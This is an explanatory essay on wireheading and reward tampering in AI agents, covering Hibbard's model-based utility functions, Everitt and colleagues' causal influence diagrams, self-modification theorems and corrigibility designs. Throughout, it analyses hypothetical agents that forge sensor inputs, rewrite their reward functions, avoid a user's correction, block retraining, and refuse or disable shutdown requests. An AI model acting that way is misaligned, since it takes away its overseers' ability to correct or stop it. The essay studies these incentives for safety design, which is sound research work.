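A chess program starts with a representation of the board, so its designers can give utility 1 to winning positions. Writing a utility function over states is harder when the agent has to learn a model of its world, because the model containing those states does not exist yet. Hibbard notes that utility functions over pre-programmed models were already common, and presents the extension to learned models as the new part of his proposal.

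The idea came partly from introspection. Hibbard couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he couldn't hear them. He judged they were reasonably happy, relying on a mental model of the house built from past observations. A film on television changes what he sees and hears but not his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows films are make-believe and updates a separate model.

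### From a history to a utility

The agent first looks for the single program that best explains its history. Programs here may make random choices, so each program *q* gives a history *h* some probability P(*h* | *q*). The agent picks

λ(*h*) = the program *q* with the largest P(*h* | *q*) · ρ(*q*),

where the prior ρ(*q*) favours short programs, as in AIXI.

To illustrate P(*h* | *q*), Hibbard uses a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It produces the percepts 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin produces them with probability 0.125. These probabilities are so close that the shorter program is more probable given this history, since each extra bit of length halves the prior. If the agent has instead seen 30 percepts, 24 of them 1s, that history is about 324 times as probable under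 the first program as under the fair coin. The first program is then more probable even if it is eight bits longer.

Hibbard prefers a single program that makes random choices to AIXI's average over many programs, because researchers already had practical methods for learning such programs. The paper's examples use dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe how each variable depends on the others' values one step earlier. No known algorithm finds the best program in every case, so a real agent would search a limited set and settle for a good one.

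This first step does not protect the agent, because Ring and Orseau's arguments don't depend on how it predicts. The protection comes from the second step, where the agent computes utility from the program's internal states. Let *z* be a state history, meaning a full sequence of internal states that *q* = λ(*h*) might have passed through while producing *h*. The designer's function *u*_q(*h*, *z*) scores the actions and percepts together with those states. Since the agent cannot observe *z*, it takes an average:

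*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*), summed over all state histories *z*.

If utility depends on one yes-or-no fact, such as whether an apricot is on the plate now, the sum reduces to two terms, each the probability of an answer times its utility. The sum is the average over hidden states that any utility agent computes, except that this agent has learned its own model and uses only the most probable one.

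### Learning first, valuing later

The agent starts without a model, so Hibbard first gives it a training utility function that makes it act to learn about its environment. Later it switches to the mature utility function, which is computed from the learned model. The designer can choose when to switch based on experience with similar agents, or let the agent choose by checking how well its model predicts. In most real settings the agent should keep learning after the switch, so its utility would mix the two functions or alternate between them.

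Hibbard restated the proposal in the book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests using the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function for training. This function is a good fit because a knowledge-seeking agent gains little from a delusion box. But the book also warns that knowledge-seeking agents are prone to unintended harmful actions, so a powerful agent could be dangerous during training. It later proposes a first-stage agent that builds its model only by observation, learning from the actions of many surrogate agents that each interact with one person.

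Whether a designer can write the mature function at all depends on what is known in advance. Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

- **Complete knowledge.** The designer programs the model and defines utility on it directly, as in chess.
- **Partial knowledge.** The designer knows that the environment contains certain kinds of things, such as people or apricots, and writes a specification of them. The agent later looks for whatever matches the specification in its learned model. Agents built for the physical world belong here.
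- **No knowledge.** There is nothing to specify, so a model-based utility function is impossible.

The method is therefore meant only for the first two cases. Hibbard argues that a reward signal does not make the third workable, because a designer who trusts the environment to tell the agent accurately what it should do already knows something significant about that environment.

### Three lamps, one of them unseen

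The first of Hibbard's two examples has three hidden variables, each true or false. We can picture them as three lamps in a row, *L*, *M* and *R* for left, middle and right. At each step the middle lamp copies what the left lamp showed one step earlier, and the right lamp copies the middle one. The left lamp comes on if exactly one of the other two was on, but with probability 0.01 it does the opposite. Writing ⊕ for "exactly one of the two is on":

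*L*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ ⊕ *R*ₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01

*M*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁

*R*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁

The agent has two sensors, which show the left and right lamps. It also has a switch, the delusion box, that disconnects both sensors and replaces their readings with any values the agent chooses. At each step the agent also guesses "on" or "off". Its mature utility is 1 if the guess matches the environment variable that the sensors do not show, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions do not affect the lamps.

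During training the agent tries the switch and learns what it does. With the sensors connected, the readings usually repeat a seven-step sequence. Two on-off variables following fixed rules would repeat within four steps, so there must be a third. If the agent disconnects its sensors for a few steps, the sequence usually resumes without losing its place, so the memory must be outside the sensors. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidates of the simplest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence. The random flips could still mislead the agent, for instance if they coincided with the steps where it guessed "on", but this becomes very unlikely as training gets longer.

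Once the agent has the right model, guessing is easy. The middle lamp always shows what the left lamp showed one step earlier, so an agent that has just seen the left lamp knows the answer and gets utility 1. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives its accuracy as 0.99, but under these rules the guess is certain.)

If the agent uses the switch, it can make its sensors show anything, but this doesn't affect the middle lamp, which the utility function refers to. Using the switch also stops the agent from seeing the left lamp, so it has to calculate forward from the last values it saw. At each step there is a 1% chance of a flip that it cannot see.

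| Steps without observation | Chance that no flip has occurred | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The middle column is 0.99 raised to the number of steps. The last column is higher because not every flip affects the middle lamp when the agent guesses, and two flips can cancel out. If flips at *m* of the unobserved steps would affect that lamp, the guess is right when an even number of them happened, which has probability (1 + 0.98^*m*)/2. Here *m* is 6 after ten steps and 57 after a hundred. Eventually the agent does no better than chance, and its average utility falls to 0.5. Even one step of forgery lowers its expected utility at the next guess by 0.01 and has no benefit, so the agent leaves its sensors connected.

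In the second example, utility refers to a variable that the agent does observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent gets utility 1 for predicting the next value correctly. It can be sure three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always forges the sensor reading, which it can set as it likes, it averages 0.5. When the agent forges the reading for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so it learns that the environment holds a value separate from the reading. The specification "the variable that is observed" matches that value rather than the reading.

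### Gaining nothing from forgery and losing something by it

Hibbard gives a general reason for both results. To maximise utility, the agent needs more accurate estimates of the environment's variables, so it has to keep observing. This reason combines two distinct claims, that forged percepts don't benefit the agent and that they harm it.

As already shown, the first claim holds whenever the agent scores states with a fixed model that includes the forgery. The second claim also requires that true percepts give the agent new information about the things it values, and that the agent still has a choice to make that the information could improve.

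Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic environment observation loses its value once the agent has an accurate model. If the lamps never flipped at random, an agent that had learned the rules and the lamps' current values could guess correctly forever with its sensors disconnected. It would have no reason either to forge its readings or to avoid forging them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic. That is fair for the universe as a whole, but an agent's incentives depend on whether the things it values are uncertain enough to be worth observing.

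Even the second example, which is random, allows some forgery. It compares an agent that always forges the reading with one that never does. But an agent that has learned the four-step rhythm needs to look only once after each change, so it can forge the other three readings and still average 0.875.

Both examples also reward the agent for correct guesses, so better knowledge directly increases its utility. The apricot agent, by contrast, gains nothing from looking at the plate once it has tried to place the apricot and can do nothing more. It would then have no reason to object if somebody covered the camera, and it will not necessarily protect its sensors.

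An agent may want to observe more than its designers expected when observation has value. Hibbard says model-based utility functions may motivate agents to increase their ability to observe their environment. An agent that values a person's health would then have a reason to keep that person under surveillance.

### Utility that ignores the state of the sensors

Everitt and Hutter give a formal version of the first claim. They split the environment state *s* into the delusion function *d*, which here acts only on the reward, and the inner state *š*, which is everything else, including the chessboard or the plate. They call a utility function inner-state-based if its value depends only on *š*. For such a function, the value of an action *a* is

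*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*š*, *d* | *a*) · *u*(*š*, *d*), summed over all *š* and *d*

= Σ P(*š*, *d* | *a*) · *u*(*š*), because *u* ignores *d*

= Σ P(*š* | *a*) · *u*(*š*), summed over all *š*.

The value no longer depends on the delusion function. Two actions that lead to the same inner states with the same probabilities have the same value, whatever they do to the reward channel. The theorem covers a single action with no later choices, so it shows that tampering brings no gain, but not whether it brings a loss. Everitt and Hutter argue elsewhere in the paper that this is usually enough, because tampering takes deliberate effort that the agent could use for something else.

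The result also holds approximately. If changing *d* can alter the utility of a state by at most ε, the value of any action is within ε of what it would be if utility ignored *d*, so the agent will never give up more than 2ε of that utility to tamper. With ε = 0.01, for example, it might accept a 0.89 chance of a real apricot instead of a 0.90 chance if the first option let it tamper, but it would not accept a 0.80 chance.

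Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest a class of functions for which ε would be small. They represent a state as a long string of bits, apply the same scoring rule to every short stretch of the string, and add up the scores. If the reward channel takes up only a small part of the string, tampering with it can change only a small part of the total. This works only if the string is laid out roughly like the world it represents and the designer cares equally about all parts of that world. The second condition might suit someone who values happy people wherever they live, but it does not suit the apricot agent, because one plate takes up as little of the string as the wiring does.

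The theorem fails for some utility functions over states. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is *u*(*s*) = *d*(*u*′(*s*)), where *u*′ gives the inner reward and *d* converts it into the observed reward. This is a function of the environment state, because the reward channel, the wire from the observer's button, is part of the environment. But an agent that maximises it is a reward maximiser. If there is no apricot on the plate and the channel is fixed at 1, the agent's utility is still 1. Defining utility over states therefore isn't enough by itself, and the function also has to exclude the wire.

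Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard, in private correspondence, considered model-based utility functions different in spirit from inner-state-based ones. They reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both. The argument does apply to the lamps, where utility depends on the guess and the middle lamp, not on the sensors.

### Whether the agent can steer what it learns

The best model λ(*h*) changes as the history grows, so the agent could score a possible future with either its current model or the model it would have learned by then. Taken literally, Hibbard's formulas fit the model to whichever history the agent is scoring, but the proof for the lamps uses one fixed model.

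Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if a locked drawer contains apricots and 0 otherwise. It has two models of the drawer, "empty" with weight 0.6 and "full" with weight 0.4. A scent detector beeps with probability 0.5 if the drawer is empty and 0.8 if it is full. The best model is "empty", so utility is now 0. If the agent uses the detector and hears a beep, the weights become 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 for "empty" and 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32 for "full". "Full" is then the best model, and utility becomes 1. The agent predicts with "empty", so it expects a beep half the time. If it scores futures with re-fitted models, using the detector therefore raises its expected utility from 0 to 0.5, even though its present model implies that there are no apricots and the detector can't put any there.

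The agent would then also have a use for a delusion box. After the beep, one silent reading would make "empty" the best model again, so the agent should disconnect the detector as soon as it hears a beep. Forged readings would keep true readings out, but they would not strengthen "full", because a model that predicts a forgery with certainty cannot become less probable relative to another model when the forgery appears. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, mentions a similar possibility, that a clever agent might deliberately change how it represents the world to wirehead indirectly.

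This kind of steering has a limit. If the drawer is empty, the chance that evidence will ever make "full" more probable than "empty" is at most 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, however the agent chooses its readings. Likewise, if the leading model is true, a rival with a thousandth of its weight has at most a one in a thousand chance of overtaking it. Steering is therefore most useful when the leading models are close in weight, or when there are very many rivals.

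An agent that averages over both models has no such incentive. Its utility is 0.4 before the reading. Afterwards it is 0.516 with probability 0.62 or 0.211 with probability 0.38, which averages to 0.4. The incentive arises for an agent that picks the single best model, because its utility jumps when one model overtakes another.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* removes the incentive by fitting the model to the present history and scoring every future with that model. It writes utility as a function of two histories, *u*(*h*ₘ, *h*), where *h*ₘ determines the model and *h* is the future being scored. The agent uses the same model to predict and to score. In the drawer example, that model gives utility 0 whether or not the detector beeps, so the agent gains nothing by using the detector.

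This has two drawbacks. First, an agent that plans with one model as if it were certain assigns no value to finding out that the model is wrong, which is one reason to keep some of the training function after the switch. Second, the utility function will change when the agent next updates its model. Hibbard wants these updates, because a model learned from limited experience is only an approximation, but acknowledges that the agent might act to prevent them. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe the same trade-off for agents that judge futures by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by changing the function, but it can have a motive to stop anyone else from changing it, which makes this partly a problem of self-modification.

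### Finding John Smith in the model

One of Hibbard's example specifications is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise." The designer might supply Smith's name and address, a physical description, photographs and recordings. The agent then has to find the part of its learned model that represents Smith, and within it the part that represents his health. Hibbard assumes that the utility function comes with algorithms for this and does not discuss how they would work. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The match may also change as the model changes.

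With the lamps, this assumption is harmless because only one variable is unobserved. A learned model of a town would be much harder to search. Besides John Smith, it might represent his medical record and his doctor's opinion of him, both of which normally correlate with his health. If the specification matches the record instead of Smith, the agent still has a proper utility function over environment states. It then has a good reason to edit the record, though no reason to deceive itself about what the record contains. Hibbard's examples do not address this failure because the match in them is correct from the start.

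Everitt and Hutter regard having to specify the utility function by hand as the main drawback of utility agents. Specifying it is especially hard if the agent's internal representation is opaque to its designers, as in a neural network. In an early version of his paper, which Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard accepted a related drawback, that the utility function has no simple mathematical expression. Matching a specification to a learned model has since become a separate research problem.

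The way the agent selects its model adds another difficulty. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about AIXI and utility functions, objected that the approximate models in a related proposal are chosen to predict sensory inputs correctly, not utilities. The objection also applies to λ(*h*). Suppose one program represents the thing on the plate as fruit, another represents it as wax, and both predict the same percepts. The agent will use whichever program is shorter, and that choice will determine whether its utility is 1 or 0.

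### Wrong models

The protection against self-delusion requires a reasonably accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair.

A bad model causes trouble for any agent, as the reply says, but the trouble may not be of the simple kind. A model can be accurate about pistols and hair dryers and wrong about the agent's own sensors. Testing would probably catch an agent that confuses pistols with hair dryers, but it might miss one that believes lifting a picture puts apricots on the plate, because designers who check the agent's work through its camera will see the same frames it does.

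Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for rational, self-improving agents above a certain level of ability, although many researchers expected such agents to choose not to do it. He listed binding the utility function to the real world as a possible solution, citing Hibbard's proposal, but said it was not obvious how to do this. He also argued that no agent can perfectly predict the results of its actions. If an agent judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, it would misjudge one in a hundred, and a machine making trillions of decisions per second would go wrong as soon as it was switched on.

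That calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every decision as a decision about self-modification and every mistake as fatal. Hibbard had already conceded the more modest point that an agent may make a mistake or be unable to stop other agents from corrupting it. Yampolskiy's doubt about binding is more serious, because the lamp example shows only what an agent does once its utility function refers to the right variable.

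## Tampering with the evaluator, its inputs and the agent's model

In Hibbard's lamp example, the agent cannot alter the rule that scores its guesses. In a real machine, that rule is a program, the environment model is data in memory, and the sensors are attached hardware. All three are part of the world, so a capable agent may be able to alter them. An agent whose utility depends on the apricot gains nothing by forging a camera frame, but it may still have a reason to replace the program that computes its utility, or to stop someone else from replacing it.

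In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues sort these possibilities by target. They consider agents with an implemented reward function, usually a program, that turns information about the state into the number the agent maximises. Reward-function tampering means improperly influencing this function or the feedback that trains it. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could do this by writing its own update that always returns the highest reward. Input tampering targets the information the function receives, as with the fake diamonds on the camera lens. A self-driving car would do this if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving.

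What counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. They hope the implemented reward function will come to match the one they want, provided certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. An agent tampers with the function when it breaks those conditions. Designers also intend the agent's inputs to vary only in certain ways. A robot may change its camera's view by turning its head, but it tampers with its input if it tapes a picture to the lens. If designers mistakenly give some state a high reward and the agent goes there, that is a simpler failure and not tampering of either kind.

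### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem with one node for each variable. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

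To check whether an agent might want to influence a variable *X*, we look for a path of arrows that starts at a decision, passes through *X* and ends at a utility node:

decision → … → *X* → … → utility

If there is no such path, influencing *X* cannot be an instrumental goal, because either the agent cannot affect *X* or *X* does not affect anything the agent maximises.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. This second path means the system may gain by changing the opinions, for example with posts that stir strong emotions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the choice of posts to them, so the system cannot have a goal of influencing them. The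 paper proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. The changed opinions then have no path to the reward, but the predicted clicks do, so the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

For diagrams with a single decision, the paper proves that no better test is possible from the arrows alone. There can be no incentive without a path, whatever the probabilities are, and if there is a path, at least one choice of probabilities produces an incentive. The incentive may still be absent in a particular case, because the users in question might click on the same posts whatever their opinions. A diagram can therefore rule incentives out, provided the designer has drawn every arrow that belongs there, but it cannot prove that they are present or measure their strength.

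The test also covers only changes an agent would gain from, but an agent can change a variable as a side effect without having any use for the change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes incentive from intention, which it relates to the reasons an agent chose its policy. An incentive depends instead on whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

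If a variable affects utility only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to learn more from it. In a fitness-tracking example, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, classify the incentive to influence the user's physical activity as one for direct control, and those to influence the step count and the tracker's firmware as ones for information. If utility depends only on the plate, the apricot agent's camera is like the step count, so the agent may have a reason to clean the lens but not to tape a picture over it.

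### Rocks, diamonds and a correction

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the agent's observed reward is

*D* · (diamonds in the goal area) + *R* · (rocks in the goal area),

where *D* and *R* are two numbers that make up the implemented reward function. The designers intend *D* = 1 and *R* = −1, but the agent starts with the signs reversed, so rocks pay and diamonds cost.

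When the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets both numbers to their intended values. Two other tiles represent where the numbers are stored, and stepping on one flips the sign of its number. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on these two tiles.

A standard reward maximiser breaks both conditions. It scores each future state with the reward function in place at that time, so it maximises the sum of *r*(*s*ₜ; θₜ) over future steps, where θₜ is the function at time *t*. It therefore sets both numbers to 1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. This is possible because the agent's action affects the next reward function, and through it the next reward, as the path in the diagram shows.

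Schmidhuber met this problem when designing his self-rewriting Gödel machine, and solved it by having the agent score every future state with its current reward function. At time *k* the agent maximises the sum of *r*(*s*ₜ; θₖ), which does not depend on later reward functions. The agent cannot change θₖ either, because it was set before the agent acted. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

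The later functions still matter in one way, because they will determine what the agent does later. An agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Designers can have the agent either account for such reversals when it plans or ignore them.

An agent that foresees the reversal expects to collect diamonds after a correction, which its present function scores at −1. It can prevent this by keeping its present function. Its action affects the next reward function, which affects its next action and therefore the resulting state, which the present function scores. The agent therefore avoids the user, leaves the two numbers alone and gathers rocks.

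An agent that ignores the reversal makes its plans as if its current reward function will determine all its later actions. In the diagram of that plan, no path leads from the next reward function to any reward, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding the user or flipping the numbers. It takes the direct route past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach. The three designs then end up with these rewards per step:

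| Design | What it delivers | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Present function, foresees later changes | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Present function, ignores later changes | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The foreseeing agent does worst here because its initial reward function was wrong. If the function had been right and the danger were an accidental change, foresight would help, because the ignoring agent would walk across either of the two number tiles if it lay on the shortest route, and would then act on the flipped number. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the designer to decide whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

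The ignoring agent accepts correction but does not seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep gathering rocks. An agent designed to learn the intended reward function from the user would have a reason to visit that corner.

Existing learning algorithms may differ in this respect. SARSA, which learns from the action the agent takes next, may in some variants behave like the foreseeing agent. Q-learning, which learns from the action that currently looks best even if the agent takes a different one, may behave like the ignoring agent.

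### What the arrows leave out

These conclusions depend on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This requirement fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. It also fails if developers inspect the function before deciding whether to keep the agent running, since its contents would then affect what happens to the agent.

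The reward function must also be uninformative about how the world will change. If the user's reaction to an altered function would reveal something useful, such as where the user is about to go, a foreseeing agent might alter the function to see the reaction. The ignoring agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe the later functions.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward it assigns to a time step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in place at that step. Everitt and colleagues give no failure case for this assumption, but it excludes, for example, a function that gives extra reward when the next reward function gives high rewards. Such a function would create a direct path from the next reward function to the present agent's reward.

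If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a foreseeing agent can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. An ignoring agent has no instrumental goal concerning the function, and this result requires only that the function be private and state-based. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions will not fully hold in many settings, and recommend judging case by case how far reality departs from them.

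### Rewards computed from beliefs

Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. An agent that would never edit its reward function might still tape fake diamonds to its camera lens, because the same function would then return a higher number. This action changes how observations depend on the environment's state, which changes the observation and therefore the reward.

The strength of the incentive depends partly on whether the agent and the reward function share a camera. If they do, a fake picture also deprives the agent of information it may need. If they use separate cameras, the agent could block the reward function's camera without affecting its own.

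Hibbard's remedy amounts to applying the reward function to the agent's belief state, which might be a list of probabilities or, in a neural network, a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The reward function needs a way to interpret those numbers, and Everitt and colleagues point out that their meaning depends on the environment model that produced them.

In one example, the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90% confident that it is in state 1. One model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Both models can make the same predictions, but a reward function that reads the numbers in a fixed order will treat the same belief in opposite ways depending on the model.

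Suppose an agent represents its belief as two probabilities, the first for "apricot on the plate" and the second for "empty plate", and its reward is the first number. If it is 90% confident that the apricot is there, it gets 0.9. Engineers then retrain the model, and the order of the numbers happens to reverse. The same belief now earns 0.1, while certainty that the plate is empty, now written (1, 0), earns 1. The retrained agent will clear the plate, although neither the room nor the reward function has changed.

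An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the retraining. Under its present model, an empty plate is worth 0, so the agent would give up almost 0.9 per step to keep that model. It would resist even if the new model predicted better. It could also protect its objective by making sure someone rewrites the reward function to match the new encoding, but blocking the retraining may be easier.

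Hibbard observes that an agent cannot judge a better model by looking forward with its existing one, so it has to learn the better model by looking back over its history. In his framework, by contrast, this learning happens automatically, and the agent does not have to choose or approve each update. However, an agent that foresees an update may still act to prevent it.

The design that ignores later changes gives the agent no instrumental goal to influence its model, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed. At each step the agent plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions, and as if it will learn nothing about the world from future models. This does not fix the reversed encoding, however. The agent lets the engineers retrain it and then clears the plate, so someone still has to keep the reward function and the model consistent with each other.

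Everitt and colleagues combine this design with current-reward-function optimisation. The combined agent uses its current reward function and model to score predicted beliefs, and ignores later changes to either. Under their assumptions, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its inputs, but it does the intended task only if two further conditions hold.

The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can get reward by bringing about beliefs that the function misinterprets, without tampering with anything. A correct interpretation is possible in principle because the agent doesn't tamper with its model, so the relationship between states and beliefs stays stable between updates.

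The observations must also sometimes reveal how the task is going, as they must for history-based rewards. Training a model only to predict observations encourages it to track the plate only if the plate might affect some future observation. This condition holds in the gridworld with fake diamonds. The agent starts with a clear view, and if it tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear, so the positions of the real diamonds still matter for predicting what it may see later. If a picture permanently covered the apricot agent's only camera, its model could stop representing the plate without predicting any worse. Designers can reduce this risk by giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives the agent a reason to produce a history that reveals how the task went.

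### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A more radical form of tampering is available to an agent that can edit its own program. Hibbard asks whether an agent whose utility function prevents self-delusion might replace that function with one that does not. To answer this, he lets each policy π choose both an action *a*′ and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. The value of a policy is

*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · *v*(π′, *ha*′)

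*v*(π, *ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(π, *hao*),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The first line adds the present utility to the discounted value of continuing with the new policy. The second averages over the next percept. The agent picks the action and next policy with the highest value, and keeps its present policy if nothing is strictly better.

Hibbard proves that such an agent never changes its policy. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have a higher value than the original after some next percept. But the original policy also picks the best available action and next policy at that point, so no policy can have a higher value, which contradicts the assumption. The agent values both policies with the same utility function *u*, so it gains nothing by installing one that is easier to satisfy.

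The theorem requires a constant discount factor. Suppose instead that the agent gives weight 1 to utility now, 0.5 to utility one step ahead and 0.4 to utility two steps ahead. It can have a utility of 1 at the next step or 1.5 at the step after that. It now prefers to wait for the 1.5, because 0.4 · 1.5 = 0.6 is more than 0.5. One step later it will prefer to take the 1, because 1 is more than 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75. The agent would therefore gain now by modifying itself so that it still waits at the next step. With a constant discount factor of 0.8, it prefers to wait at both steps, because waiting is worth 0.96 against 0.8 at first and 1.2 against 1 one step later.

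Hibbard also assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict gain. The theorem holds for any utility function over histories, including the reward maximiser's. It therefore shows only that the agent will keep whatever protection against forged percepts its utility function already provides.

The rule about strict gains matters. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) note that Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. Another policy might be equally good by the agent's own calculation and still make a disastrous change. To find a guarantee that covers every optimal policy, they compared three ways of valuing the future.

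Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose utility averages 0.6 per step if the agent keeps playing properly and 0.1 if it plays carelessly. With γ = 0.9, a constant utility of 1 per step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so proper play is worth 6 and careless play is worth 1.

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy expected to choose later moves | Value of playing on | Value of entering the command |
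|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because it scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but expects to keep playing well however it modifies itself. It therefore sees no difference between the options and might accidentally enter the command or damage its own circuitry. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that entering the command would make it careless.

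The paper proves that, however the realistic agent breaks ties, every policy it adopts keeps choosing optimal actions by the original utility function. The guarantee covers only the histories that actually occur, so a modified policy may be bad in situations the agent never reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing code with a faster version that behaves the same way. The theorem requires that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions of its percepts depend on self-modifications as such. It does not cover input tampering. The realistic chess agent would not enter the command, but it might hack the chess program to report that it had won.

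The realistic agent plans like the agent that protected its rocks, and the ignorant agent plans like the one that accepted correction. The 2016 paper treats ignorance as a danger, but the later analysis of tampering treats it as a possible safety feature. Both assessments are right, because an agent that is indifferent to what happens to its reward function has no reason to resist a user's correction or to prevent an accidental change.

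Realism also has drawbacks, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues list three. If the designers specified the original utility function wrongly, the agent will resist attempts to fix it. If they planned for the agent to learn its values by replacing that function over time, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. And since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run, the agent may remove the part of its program that makes it explore.

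### Small errors that accumulate

All of these theorems assume that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best. If this agent can modify itself, a slightly bad choice can replace its policy with a much worse one, whereas an agent that can't modify itself can correct its course at each step.

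They show that the worst-case loss after *t* steps grows like ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.07 at the twentieth, 1.7 at the fiftieth, and the maximum of 10 from the sixty-seventh onward. The loss grows because of discounting. A change that destroys all value from 66 steps ahead onward reduces the present discounted value by less than 0.01, so an agent with an error of 0.01 may accept it.

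Other imperfections do not accumulate in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the corresponding bound stays at 2 · 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The same is true of errors in its beliefs about the environment or in its discount factor, because the agent still protects an objective that is nearly right. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical agent may do much better, but they show that optimising almost perfectly does not guarantee a small loss.

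Self-modification may also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that edits itself only when it can prove an immediate gain in utility. Each edit may widen the range of policies the agent can reach, for example because a more flexible policy fits the existing data better. If the range grows wide enough, the conditions for learning reliably from limited data can fail, even though every edit brought a proven immediate gain.

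### Combining foresight with correction

The foreseeing agent resists correction, while the ignoring agent is careless about accidents. Some recent designs address the resistance to correction by shortening the agent's horizon. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the agent optimises only the present step, and foresight comes from an overseer's approval of each action. The paper uses the path test to prove that this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent may have an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can still have an incentive to control the present step's state, reward and approval, so the result does not rule out tampering that brings an immediate benefit.

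*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) also uses a short horizon, but aims to keep the behaviour that a long-term goal would produce. It treats the goal as part of the environment state, so actions can change it. A goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that people send through designated channels. Hudson's construction makes almost any goal corrigible by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty and then removing its reason to do so.

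Suppose an agent wants to reach a target but may receive a shutdown request on the way. Going straight there and refusing any request is worth 0.9. Taking a detour to press a button that blocks requests is worth 0.8, because it takes longer. Going straight there and accepting requests is worth 0.45. The agent will refuse requests, and if its designers forbid refusal, it will press the button.

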